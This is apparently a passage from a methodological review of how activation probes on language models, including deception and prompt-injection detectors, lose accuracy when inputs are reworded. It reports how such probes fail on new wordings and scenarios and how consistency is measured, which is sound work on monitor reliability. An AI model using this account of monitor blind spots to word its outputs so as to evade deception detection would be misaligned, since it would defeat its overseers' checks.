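So far the probe has stayed the same while the test templates changed, but the training templates are also a sample, and a different set would have produced a different probe. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for deception probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They placed the same factual statements after two system prompts (instructions that come before a conversation), one telling the model to be honest and the other telling it to deceive. They then trained the probe to distinguish which prompt the model had received.

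A set of 2,000 probes trained on Gemma 2 9B varied in the prompt pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens that supplied the activations. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variance in AUROC. Layer explained 2.7 per cent, the facts 2.5 per cent and the tokens 0.6 per cent, and the rest was unexplained. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0 per cent.

Cooney and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their probe reads the model's activation as it answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. They trained a separate version of the probe for each of three wordings of that question. Median balanced accuracy over 30 models was 0.82 for "did you lie", 0.79 for a question about whether the model was being honest, and 0.79 for one about whether its answer was truthful.

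Part of the contrast comes from what each group varied. The three follow-up questions mean nearly the same thing. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 34 prompt pairs that only rephrase the contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and 23 about particular behaviours, such as white lies, bluffing and concealment, including seven controls that involve no deception. A probe trained on bluffing and one trained on concealment have learned different tasks, so the 70.6 per cent reflects differences in meaning as well as wording. Each of the three follow-up probes was also trained and used with the same question, while the deception probes were trained on simple facts and then applied to scenarios that had their own prompts.

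The figures are also on different scales, because a share of variance depends on what else varies. Natarajan and colleagues kept the model fixed within each analysis. In the 90 scores that Cooney and colleagues published, the model varies too, and the same kind of split attributes about 88 per cent of the variance to the choice of model and under 2 per cent to the choice of question. The question's share is small partly because the models differ so much.

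The choice of question can matter a good deal within a single model. The gap between the best and worst question averaged 0.05 and reached at least 0.10 in five models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.87 with "did you lie" and 0.73 with the honesty question. Gemma 2 9B had its best score, 0.79, with the truthfulness question and scored 0.70 with "did you lie". These differences partly cancel in the medians, but a researcher who tried one question on one model could get a score 0.1 away from what an equally reasonable question would have given.

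Results vary even more across datasets, which differ in both wording and content. David and colleagues report standard deviations of accuracy of 0.25 to 0.30 across held-out datasets, against about 0.01 across random folds, but these figures are not quite comparable. On the 22 datasets with only one class, a shift in scores can push accuracy towards 0 or 1. All five types of probe scored below 3 per cent on one harmless set of tool-use conversations. The 0.01 also appears to be the spread of AUROC in percentage points, which would be 0.0001 on the usual scale.

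AUROC allows a fairer comparison. The linear probe's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.164 across the seven datasets with both classes. Its average of 0.814 therefore has a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.15, even though it was calculated from nearly 45,000 messages. Scores varied so little across the random folds because each fold had essentially the same mixture of datasets.

### What to report

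A table with one row per held-out template should come first, because an average can hide which templates produced it. The seven mixed datasets show why. Here are the accuracies, in per cent, of the linear probe and an attention probe, which combines activations from the whole message with learned weights:

| Held-out dataset | Messages | Linear | Attention | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 5,000 | 21.7 | 77.5 | +55.8 |
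| BIPIA | 15,000 | 40.4 | 36.7 | −3.7 |
| Deepset | 546 | 76.6 | 84.2 | +7.6 |
| Jailbreak Classification | 1,044 | 94.4 | 96.3 | +1.9 |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 76.7 | 72.5 | −4.2 |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.6 | +0.6 |
| SafeGuard | 8,236 | 97.5 | 96.2 | −1.3 |

The attention probe is ahead by 8.1 points on average, but almost all of that lead comes from AgentDojo. Without AgentDojo, the average lead is 0.15 points. The interval for the difference is about ±20 points when datasets are the unit. Comparing the two probes dataset by dataset is still the right approach, because any difficulty that affects both probes equally cancels out.

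Each row of the table should include the number of items. With 20 items per template, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.08 at an accuracy of 0.85, so a spread that is informative with 200 items could be due entirely to chance with 20. The table should also give each template's family and full text, so readers can judge what kinds of wording the test covered.

The next figure to report is the accuracy on the worst template, along with the number of templates tested. If accuracies follow a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the earlier example, the lowest of ten will be about 0.73 on average and the lowest of forty about 0.68. Testing more templates usually gives a lower minimum for the same probe, and readers should not count that against the probe.

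The interval should be reported with its unit, as in "0.85 ± 0.057 over ten templates", and with a note on whether it also accounts for the choice of items. Even a probe that reaches the required accuracy on all ten independently chosen templates could fail on a quarter of all such templates, because a probe with that failure rate would pass ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time.

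## How much accuracy do probes lose on wordings they were not trained on?

Some probes lose almost no accuracy on new wordings and others fall to chance, and the amount of rewording does not predict the loss well. One probe for dangerous situations still worked fairly well on unfamiliar kinds of conversation, while a probe for cause and effect fell to chance when the same questions appeared in a different template. In several studies, researchers also trained a new probe on the new wording. It usually did well, so the activations still contained information about the property, but the original probe failed to detect it. The exceptions were typing errors, odd word order and translation, where even new probes were less accurate.

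### The same questions in five templates

Ding and Zhang (2026) made the most direct comparison, though a small one, in *Causal Tongue-Tie*. They took 80 yes-or-no questions from CLadder, a benchmark of causal reasoning. Each question describes an imaginary world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. The probe uses the activation at the prompt's last token to predict the answer that the description supports. To test wording, they put the questions into five templates (original, short, passive, indirect and Chinese) and used layer 16 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

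They first fitted a separate probe on each template and scored it on other questions in that template. Accuracy averaged 0.980. Then they applied each probe, unchanged, to the other four templates, and accuracy averaged 0.672. In the table, each row is a training template and each column a test template, with the refitted probes' scores in brackets:

| Trained on | Original | Short | Passive | Indirect | Chinese |
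|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.963) | 0.956 | 0.838 | 0.781 | 0.688 |
| Short | 0.838 | (1.000) | 0.500 | 0.719 | 0.713 |
| Passive | 0.500 | 0.631 | (0.981) | 0.938 | 0.500 |
| Indirect | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.750 | (0.981) | 0.450 |
| Chinese | 0.550 | 0.806 | 0.562 | 0.569 | (0.975) |

The Chinese template accounts for only part of the loss, because probes transferred among the four English templates still average 0.717. The direction of transfer also matters. A probe trained on the original questions scored 0.838 on the passive ones, but one trained on the passive questions scored 0.500 on the originals.

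Four of the 20 transfer accuracies are exactly 0.500. Each question has a partner that swaps cause and effect and has the opposite answer, so a probe that classifies every text the same way would score exactly 0.500. A template that shifts all the probe's outputs up or down could produce this result even if the probe still ranked the questions well. Ding and Zhang report accuracy at a fixed threshold rather than AUROC, so a new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy.

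However, the test was easier than it could have been, because training and testing used the same 80 questions, with only the wording changed. The average of 0.672 is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.11 if each training template counts as one unit.

### Rewording an instruction and adding one

Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." and tested them on the same kind of statement inside a prompt: "Is the following correct? The city of Paris is in France. Answer:". Some statements were facts about cities, either plain, negated or joined in pairs. Others gave the number of cities in a list that were in a particular country, and the rest were equations with one to three operations. Each dataset had between 1,000 and 2,000 statements, with 70 per cent used for training. The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

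For plain and negated city facts, the bare-statement probes did badly at a few layers and then recovered. For equations, AUROC dropped substantially at the layers where correctness first becomes readable from bare equations, and the gap narrowed in later layers. The remaining factual tasks had a similar drop. (Most of the layer-by-layer values appear only in plots.)

Part of the drop on equations occurs because correctness becomes readable only in later layers when the instruction is present. Even a refitted probe would therefore perform poorly in the middle layers.

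Poulis and colleagues also compared the probe directions and found that those fitted on bare statements mostly had low cosine similarity to those fitted under an instruction. AUROC on plain city facts recovered anyway. This is possible because an activation can encode the same property in several places. Suppose true statements average 1 on each of two entries and false ones average 0 on both, with little noise. A probe that uses only the first entry is at right angles to one that uses only the second, but both separate the classes perfectly. A low cosine similarity is therefore a reason to test a probe on the new wording, but it does not prove that the probe will fail.

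Changing the instruction's wording had much less effect than adding an instruction. One version asked whether the statement was correct, another whether it was TRUE or FALSE, another whether the model could evaluate its truthfulness, and a fourth asked the same about arithmetic. The directions fitted under any two of these wordings were closely aligned, even though one asked for "True" or "False" and another for "Yes" or "No".

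However, all four versions put the question first, the statement second and "Answer:" last. Control prompts suggest that this layout matters a great deal:

| Text around the statement | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" before, "Answer:" after | Mostly low |
| The same, ending in "Answer." with a full stop | Almost the same as with the colon |
| "Is the following correct?" before, nothing after | High |
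| "Green table running bright." before, "Answer:" after | Low at most layers, but higher than with an instruction |
| "Read the following sentence." before, "Answer:" after | Low at most layers, but higher than with an instruction |

The question alone hardly changed the direction. The word "Answer" changed it even after a meaningless sentence, and the question and "Answer" together changed it most. This is probably because "Answer" moves the point where the probe takes its activation. At the end of a bare statement, the model has just processed a sentence, whereas after "Answer:" it has to produce a reply, and its activation there must carry information about what comes next.

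Rewording a question within a fixed layout is a mild test of a truth probe, and adding a cue that calls for an answer is a much harder one. Even rewording had some effect. Probes trained on equations under the general instruction classified simple city facts almost perfectly, but did less well under the arithmetic instruction, even though the directions were closely aligned.

### From statements to chats and quizzes

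Changing the format of statements can shift all their probe scores at once. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained truth probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, then used them to test whether a model playing a historical figure represents that person's mistaken beliefs as true. They put each test statement in a user's turn in a chat. To correct for the shift this caused, they rescaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. Placing statements in the model's own turn instead made no significant difference to their results.

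Rescaling corrects a shift in a probe's scores, but it doesn't help if the probe no longer separates true statements from false ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which measures how firmly models hold false facts implanted through fine-tuning, includes a check for this problem. Its truth probes were trained on statements from an encyclopedia dataset, then applied to multiple-choice answers and to 80 chats, half of which agreed with the implanted falsehoods. On the chats, the probes often rated the falsehoods as true even in the original model, before fine-tuning. A high score on a chat from the fine-tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the model has adopted the falsehood, and the paper acknowledges that its probes may work less well on chats.

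*Believe It or Not* shows why an unmodified model is a useful control whenever researchers apply a probe to a new format. Without that control, they could mistake the probe's failure to transfer for a change in what the model represents.

Moving from statements to questions usually makes the task harder as well as changing its format. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), truth probes trained on simple statements transferred to pairs joined by "and" or "or" on Llama-3.1-8B, and did better with "and" on three of the topics. Transfer to question-answering benchmarks was weaker. Poulis and colleagues note that those benchmarks also cover more subjects, may contain ambiguous questions and can take more steps to answer, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

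A change of style can cost less: Mishra and colleagues' medical probes lost at most 0.16 of AUROC on average outside textbook style.

### From templates to stories and Spanish

*Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tested a much larger change. Its probes produce a list of facts from a passage. For example, given "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", they should recover which person lives in which country. The model is Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

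In the first of the method's two stages, four probes find names, countries, occupations and foods. Each probe has one direction for every possible value, such as Laos. The direction for Laos is the average of the activations that represent Laos in the training passages, minus the average over all countries. At each token, the probe reports the country with the highest score, or no country if every score is below a threshold. These probes use layer 20 of 40.

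The second stage matches each fact to a person. Activations contain a component that links related words. If a passage links Laos to Alice, this component for "Laos" is more similar to that for "Alice" than to that for "Bob". To find it, the researchers removed the linking information and looked for small changes to the activations that restored the model's correct answers about the passage. They kept 50 of the 5,120 dimensions. For each country, occupation and food in a new passage, the method picks the name whose layer 15 activation is most similar within those dimensions.

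All the training passages came from simple English templates. GPT-3.5-turbo then rewrote the passages as short stories and translated them into Spanish. Each passage contained six facts about two people. As a comparison, Feng and colleagues asked the model direct questions, such as "What is John's occupation?", and restricted its answers to the allowed values.

They scored the results by exact match and by the Jaccard index. Exact match is the share of passages for which the probe listed all six facts and no others. The Jaccard index gives partial credit by dividing the number of facts in both the probe's list and the correct list by the number in at least one of them. A list with five correct facts and one wrong one gets a Jaccard score of 5/7, or 0.71, but is not an exact match.

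| Test set | Probes, exact match | Prompting, exact match | Probes, Jaccard | Prompting, Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English templates | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| English stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The English stories are the clearest evidence that the probes lose accuracy on new wordings. Direct questions still recovered every fact in 93 per cent of the stories, so the model had the information, but the probes did so in only 55 per cent. Prompting also got much worse in Spanish, so some of the difficulty must come from the model or the translations. The gap between 0.97 and 0.26 therefore overstates how much the new language hurt the probes alone.

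The individual probes show where the errors arose. These figures are the share of passages in which each probe found exactly the right set of values:

| Probe | English templates | English stories | Spanish stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Countries | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Occupations | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Foods | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.58 |

If the four probes made errors independently, all four would be right on about 68 per cent of the English stories and 35 per cent of the Spanish ones. The full method got 55 and 26 per cent right, so most of the loss came from recognising the values and less from linking them to people. The ranking also fits how much each kind of word changes in translation. Names stay the same and many countries keep a similar spelling, but "apples" becomes "manzanas". This could be because the probes depend partly on the words themselves, or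 because the stories mention foods and occupations less directly than they mention names.

Adding "Always answer the opposite." to the start of each passage barely lowered these probes' scores. Their exact-match scores were 0.98, 0.55 and 0.24 on the three test sets, while prompting fell to 0.07 or below on all of them. The contrast with Poulis and colleagues' truth probes may arise because those probes used activations from the last token, after "Answer:", whereas Feng and colleagues use the tokens inside the passage. The probed properties also differ, and recognising a country is simpler than judging a claim.

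### New situations as well as new words

Developers often need a probe to work on inputs that differ from the training data in content as well as phrasing. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how well probes do this for three properties. One probe detects high-stakes situations, another detects replies that could injure someone, and the third detects replies that do what the user asked. All three use activations from layer 32 of Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google.

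Each property has four or six kinds of conversation. High-stakes situations, for instance, include medical notes, dialogues between doctors and patients, and conversations in which a model uses software tools. Checkervarty trained a probe on one kind and scored it on the others, first with conversations written by language models and then with examples from existing datasets. The last column gives the score of a probe trained and tested on the same kind of conversation:

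| Property | Other kinds, generated | Other kinds, real | Same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.981 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 | at least 0.984 |
| Follows the instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.980 |

All the figures are AUROC. The transferred probes kept about 54, 31 and 11 per cent of the available separation on real conversations for the three properties, using the scale from the section on building splits. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of conversation read all three properties about equally well, so the large differences reflect how well the probes transfer.

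Much of this is probably because the property covers several different behaviors. A reply can fail to follow an instruction by refusing without reason, contradicting a document or adding invented details, and a probe trained on refusals has learned little about invented details. The 0.59 is therefore not an estimate of how much rephrasing alone would lower a probe's performance. Transfer also looked easier on the generated conversations than on the real ones for all three properties, so a developer who holds out kinds of conversation within a generated dataset may overestimate how well a probe transfers.

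The term "deception" also covers several behaviours. Natarajan and colleagues tested a probe, trained with a general pair of honest and deceptive prompts, on ten datasets of scenarios. On layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, AUROC averaged 0.689. It ranged from 0.984 in a game that involves convincing someone of a falsehood to 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. On that part, the probe tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

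Better-chosen training prompts helped somewhat. The prompt pair that did best on a small validation set raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best prompt for each dataset, from those about specific kinds of deception, raised it to 0.797, but that figure is too favourable because the choice relied on the test scores. Probes refitted on 80 per cent of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

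That gap is wide partly because the refitted probes could use accidental differences between the honest and deceptive examples in each dataset, and partly because the transferred probes were also tested on new kinds of deception. In a separate experiment that comes closer to changing only the wording, Natarajan and colleagues generated scenarios for 16 types of deception, using prompts worded differently from those in training. The probe trained on the matching type scored 0.999 for evasion, 0.993 for hoaxes and 0.989 for forgery, and beat the general probe on 12 of the 16 types. But the matching probe was among the three best for only 8 types, so several probes seem to share a more general signal.

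### Has the model lost the property, or has the probe missed it?

Scores from refitted probes split the loss into two parts. Let A be the score of a probe trained and tested on the original wording, T the score of that same probe on the new wording, and R the score of a probe refitted on the new wording. Then

A − T = (A − R) + (R − T)

The first difference on the right is the accuracy that even a probe trained on the new wording loses. The second is the additional accuracy lost by keeping the old probe. For Ding and Zhang's five templates, A and R both average 0.980 and T averages 0.672, so the whole average loss comes from keeping the old probe.

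In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how changes in wording affect a model's representation of whether a statement is true. They changed statements in ways meant to preserve their meaning and trained new probes on those, so no probe had to carry over from one wording to another. If the new probes still have trouble separating true statements from false ones, the usual explanation is that the model represents the difference less clearly.

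Haller and colleagues' changes to the statements included one to five typos per statement, stray punctuation marks every 5 to 25 characters, clauses reversed in the style of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine translation into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses the labels. They chose each probe's layer using the original statements and kept that layer for the altered ones. The experiments covered ten models and four datasets, with linear probes, small neural networks and a method that asks the model directly.

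To compare such different changes, they used perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity served as a stand-in for how far a statement was from the model's training data. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The OLMo models' training data is public, so this stand-in could be checked directly for them. Versions of the statements whose six-word sequences were common in that data tended to have lower perplexity, with a correlation of −0.69 between perplexity and the logarithm of the sequences' average count.

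On simple true-or-false statements, the linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, and AUROC fell as perplexity rose. The authors summarise this as the slope of a straight line, where a more negative number means a faster decline:

| Model, linear probe | True-or-false statements | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −1.89 |
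| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −3.35 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | 0.00 |

MMLU is a large set of exam questions. Haller and colleagues joined the questions to candidate answers and labelled each combination true or false. The slopes help to compare models and datasets, but they do not show how much AUROC a probe lost from a particular change. A flat line is also ambiguous, because a probe that starts near 0.5 has little left to lose. Haller and colleagues therefore left Llama 3.2 1B, whose AUROC began at 0.59, out of their comparison of model sizes.

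Among the Llama models, Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest decline when tested with probes, but not when asked directly. On the simple statements, its slope for direct questions was −0.37, compared with −0.64 for the 8B model. The larger model could evidently still use some information that the probes did not recover. Its activations have twice as many entries as the 8B model's, which makes a probe harder to fit with the same number of statements. A weak refitted probe therefore suggests that the property has become harder to read rather than that the model has lost it.

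Typing errors can also remove the information that determines the label. An error in "Peru" may make it impossible to tell which country a short statement names. A longer message contains more clues, which may be why typos only slightly lowered the AUROC of David and colleagues' probe for malicious prompts.

Translation reduced the refitted probes' AUROC more than would be expected from the translated text's perplexity. This makes it more plausible that some of the drop on Spanish in Feng and colleagues' experiment came from the model's representation, though they used a different model and probed for different information.

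The two designs' results differ most clearly on negation. When Haller and colleagues refitted activation probes on negated statements, the probes lost no AUROC. But as the first section described, a probe trained on plain statements ranks negated ones backwards at early layers. Probes can still read truth in negated statements, but they need a different direction from the one learned on plain statements.

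Refitting a probe for each wording doesn't test whether one probe works across wordings. Cooney and colleagues' three lie probes had similar scores, so a probe can be trained on any of the three follow-up questions. But those scores don't show how well a probe trained on "did you lie" would do after a question about honesty.

### Where results are scarce

Of these studies, only Ding and Zhang's gives both transferred and refitted scores for several templates with the same meaning. It covers one model, one layer and 80 questions, and it never tests a new question in a new template. None of the studies gives comparable figures for ordinary paraphrases of factual statements. Haller and colleagues considered testing less common phrasings but found them difficult to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

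Zolfaghari's probes fell to near chance on paraphrased questions, but their task was to tell fine-tuned copies of a model apart, not to judge statements within one model. The detectors in *The Model's Tell* also did much worse when both the items and the wordings were new, but they used token probabilities instead of activations.

For deception probes, the large accuracy losses all come from tests that changed the scenario as well as the wording. A cleaner test would keep the lies and honest replies the same and reword only the conversation around them.

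## How is consistency across paraphrases measured?

Researchers can measure paraphrase consistency using either a probe's scores or its verdicts, and the same probe can look fairly steady by its scores but erratic by its verdicts.

### Three items in four wordings

Suppose a truth probe scores two true statements and one false one, each in the same four wordings, and its threshold is 0:

| Item | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Mean | Variance |
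|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.007 |
| B (true) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.167 |
| C (false) | −1.0 | −1.2 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −1.0 | 0.980 |

The probe gets two verdicts wrong, on item B in wording 2 and item C in wording 3, so its accuracy is 10/12, or 0.83. The true text scores higher in 31 of the 32 possible pairs of a true and a false text, which gives an AUROC of 0.97. Within each wording, both true items outscore the false one, so the AUROC is 1.0 for every template. A researcher who reported only those within-template values would miss that the verdicts on two of the three items change with the wording.

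### How far the scores move

The simplest measure is the variance of an item's scores across its K wordings:

V(i) = Σ (s(i,t) − s̄(i))² / (K − 1)

Here s̄(i) is the item's mean score, and the sum runs over the wordings t. The average variance over the three items is 0.718. A low variance means that an item's scores are similar across wordings, whether or not they are right. A true item that scored −2 in every wording would have a variance of zero.

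The 0.718 means little by itself, because a probe's scores have no natural unit. Multiplying the probe's weights and constant by 10 multiplies the variance by 100 without changing any of its classifications. The penalty on large weights also affects the scale, so two probes with the same direction can have very different variances.

The usual remedy is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which medical researchers use to check whether repeated measurements of the same patients agree. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. For a probe, the variance of interest is the variance between items, and the rest comes from wording. Let W be the average within-item variance and M be K times the variance of the item means, here 4 × 2.333 = 9.333. Then

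ICC = (M − W) / (M + (K − 1)W) = (9.333 − 0.718) / (9.333 + 3 × 0.718) = 0.75

The numerator subtracts W because each item's mean contains some variation from wording. An ICC of 1 means wording makes no difference, and a value near 0 means the items differ no more than they would from wording alone. Values above 0.8 or 0.9 are often considered good, though Liljequist and colleagues say the standard should depend on the use. The estimate is very rough with only three items, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.99.

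*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) uses the measure in interpretability research to test whether written explanations of what a model's internal features respond to keep their scores after rewording. Two of the scoring methods had ICCs above 0.8.

An ICC depends on the items as well as the probe. Removing item C lowers the ICC to 0.38, even though the scores of A and B don't change, because the two remaining items lie closer together. Two probes' ICCs are therefore comparable only if they are computed on the same items. The variance between items may also have nothing to do with truth, so the continent probe from the first section could have a high ICC.

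When labels are available, the researcher can instead compare the wording effect with the gap between the classes. In the example, the typical deviation within an item is √0.718, or 0.85, and the true texts score 2.5 higher on average than the false ones. A typical wording effect is therefore about a third of the gap.

### When one wording shifts every score

Suppose wording 4 added 3 to all its scores, making them 5.0, 5.0 and 0.9, so that the probe labelled the false item true.

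Two other versions of the ICC help to detect this. The consistency version ignores shifts that affect every item equally, and the absolute-agreement version treats them as error:

ICC(consistency) = (M − E) / (M + (K − 1)E)

ICC(agreement) = (M − E) / (M + (K − 1)E + (K/n)(S − E))

E is the variance left after removing both the item means and the wording means, n is the number of items, and S is n times the variance of the wording means. For the original scores, consistency is 0.73 and agreement is 0.75. After the shift, consistency is still 0.73, but agreement falls to 0.42.

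Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating all three versions. If they nearly match, the simple one is enough. If consistency is clearly higher than agreement, there is a systematic shift and the simple version is misleading. A monitor with a fixed threshold needs high agreement as well as high consistency. *AlienBench* (2026), a benchmark of novelty in models' writing, makes the same distinction by reporting both the rank correlation between prompt wordings and the average difference in scores.

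### How often the verdict changes

Verdict-based measures come from research on models' outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. In its invariance tests, a researcher changes an input in a way that should not affect the answer and counts how often the answer changes. For example, replacing one place name with another in tweets about airlines changed the verdict of Google's sentiment classifier in 20.8 per cent of cases.

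Invariance tests come from metamorphic testing in software engineering, which checks whether a program's outputs relate to each other as they should. A developer can therefore run them on real user messages that nobody has labeled.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea to factual knowledge. Their resource, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as "[X] originally aired on [Y]" and "[X] premiered on [Y]". A model fills in Y, and its consistency is the share of pattern pairs that produce the same answer. For a probe, the equivalent is

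pairwise agreement = pairs of wordings with the same verdict / all pairs of wordings

An item with K wordings has K(K − 1)/2 pairs of wordings. In the example, the verdicts agree in all 6 pairs for item A and in 3 of 6 for each of items B and C, so agreement is 12/18, or 0.67.

Much of the 0.667 agreement could arise by chance, because a probe has only two possible verdicts. Eight of the 12 verdicts are "true", so two unrelated verdicts would agree with probability (2/3)² + (1/3)², or 0.556. Fleiss' kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, is (0.667 − 0.556) / (1 − 0.556), or 0.25.

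The kappa of 0.25 and the ICC of 0.75 are calculated from the same 12 scores. Kappa is much lower because it uses only the verdicts, not how far each score is from the threshold. B's −0.5 and C's 0.3 are only just on the wrong side of the threshold, but they affect kappa as much as scores of −5 and 3 would.

Leaving out scores near the threshold can show whether flips are borderline. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, did this for models that watch a robot and rate its progress towards a written goal from 1 to 5. They counted 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success, and left out 3. In the worked example, ignoring scores between −0.6 and 0.6 would remove both wrong verdicts, and no item would flip.

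Two further measures count whole items:

flip share = items with at least two different verdicts / all items

all-correct share = items with the right verdict in every wording / all items

Here the flip share is 2/3 and the all-correct share is 1/3. Neither is comparable between studies that use different numbers of paraphrases. If each wording independently had a probability q of getting the unusual verdict, an item would flip with probability

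1 − (1 − q)^K − q^K

For q = 0.1, the figure is 18 per cent with two wordings, 34 per cent with four and 65 per cent with ten. Pairwise agreement avoids this problem because its expected value is the same for any K.

In practice, the share of items that flip grows more slowly with each added paraphrase than it would if failures were independent, because some items are more fragile than others. In one experiment in *Hallucination-R1* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 247 questions correctly. It failed on 97 of them (39 per cent) after one paraphrase and on 187 (76 per cent) after at least one of five, compared with the 92 per cent expected if failures were independent. When Jeung and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, GPT-4o gave contradictory verdicts on 33.9 per cent of the robot recordings, but a single paraphrase reversed the original verdict only 10.1 per cent of the time.

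### Why accuracy has to be reported too

The next table adds the constant probe from the first section, which scores every text 3:

| Measure | Example probe | Constant probe |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Average within-item variance | 0.72 | 0 |
| ICC | 0.75 | Undefined |
| Pairwise agreement | 0.67 | 1 |
| Flip share | 0.67 | 0 |
| All-correct share | 0.33 | 0.67 |

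The constant probe scores perfectly on three of the consistency measures. It even has the better all-correct share, although that measure accounts for correctness, because it is right about both true items in every wording. With equal numbers of true and false items, it would still get 0.5, whereas a probe that guessed at random would average 1/16. The all-correct share should therefore be reported separately for true and false items, in which case the constant probe would get 1 for true items and 0 for false ones.

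Elazar and colleagues included a similar baseline, which always gives the most common answer for a relation. It was 100 per cent consistent and 23.1 per cent accurate. Its all-correct share was also 23.1 per cent, below the 29.5 per cent of BERT-large, the best model on that measure. The all-correct share showed the baseline's weakness in this test because the questions had many possible answers.

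Training can also raise consistency while lowering accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues trained a smaller BERT model only to give matching answers across patterns, its consistency rose from 58.2 to 80.8 per cent and its accuracy fell from 45.6 to 16.9 per cent.

A model can also be consistently wrong without giving every question the same answer. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, illustrate this with a model that names Marrakesh instead of Rabat as the capital of Morocco in both English and German. Some measures can't detect such errors. *RoParQ* (2025) uses the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three wordings of each question, which is zero when the model fails on all three.

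Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, report both the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording and the share it answers correctly in at least one. They treat the second figure as an estimate of what the model knows. This makes sense for open-ended questions, where a lucky guess is unlikely, but not for probes with two verdicts, because a probe that chose at random for each of four wordings would be right at least once on 94 per cent of items.

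### Making a valid set of paraphrases

A change of verdict is an error only if the new wording keeps the meaning and the label. Elazar and colleagues checked their paraphrases by asking graduate students whether pairs of sentences had the same meaning. They mixed 156 intended paraphrases with 61 controls, which used the same names in a pattern for a different relation. The controls made it possible to detect a student who said yes to every pair. The students' answers matched the intended label for 95.5 per cent of the paraphrases and 98.3 per cent of the controls.

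Larger sets of paraphrases need automatic filters. Faghih and colleagues discarded rewrites that shared at least 80 per cent of their words with the original, because these would test very little. They then used a language model to check whether each remaining rewrite asked for the same information as the original, and another model to check that the two versions implied each other. People agreed with the results for 92 to 98 per cent of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset.

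Jeung and colleagues checked paraphrases with three language models and dropped any that at least one model flagged. In a sample of 210 paraphrases, this filter removed 24 of the 25 that people had flagged, but also 17 of the 185 that people had accepted. A filter this strict may remove valid but unusual wordings, which could be the hardest for a probe.

Even a small rate of invalid paraphrases matters because each item has several paraphrases. A language model judged that 94.6 per cent of David and colleagues' altered messages kept the user's intent. If each of ten paraphrases independently had that chance of being valid, 43 per cent of items would include at least one invalid paraphrase. The researcher should therefore read the paraphrases behind any flips before attributing the flips to the probe.

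The model also has to treat the two wordings as equivalent. If it doesn't, its activations may differ for that reason, and the inconsistency isn't a flaw in the probe. Ohmer and colleagues therefore had the tested model write its own paraphrases. A simpler check is to prompt the model to judge whether each pair is equivalent, and to report separately the pairs it judges different.

The set should also include rewrites that change the content, to show how large a meaningful change in score is. For "Paris is in France", one rewrite could be "Lima is in Peru", which changes the fact but keeps the label "true", and another could be "Paris is in Italy", which changes the label to "false". If paraphrasing changes the score about as much as reversing the label does, the probe is not usable on varied wording.

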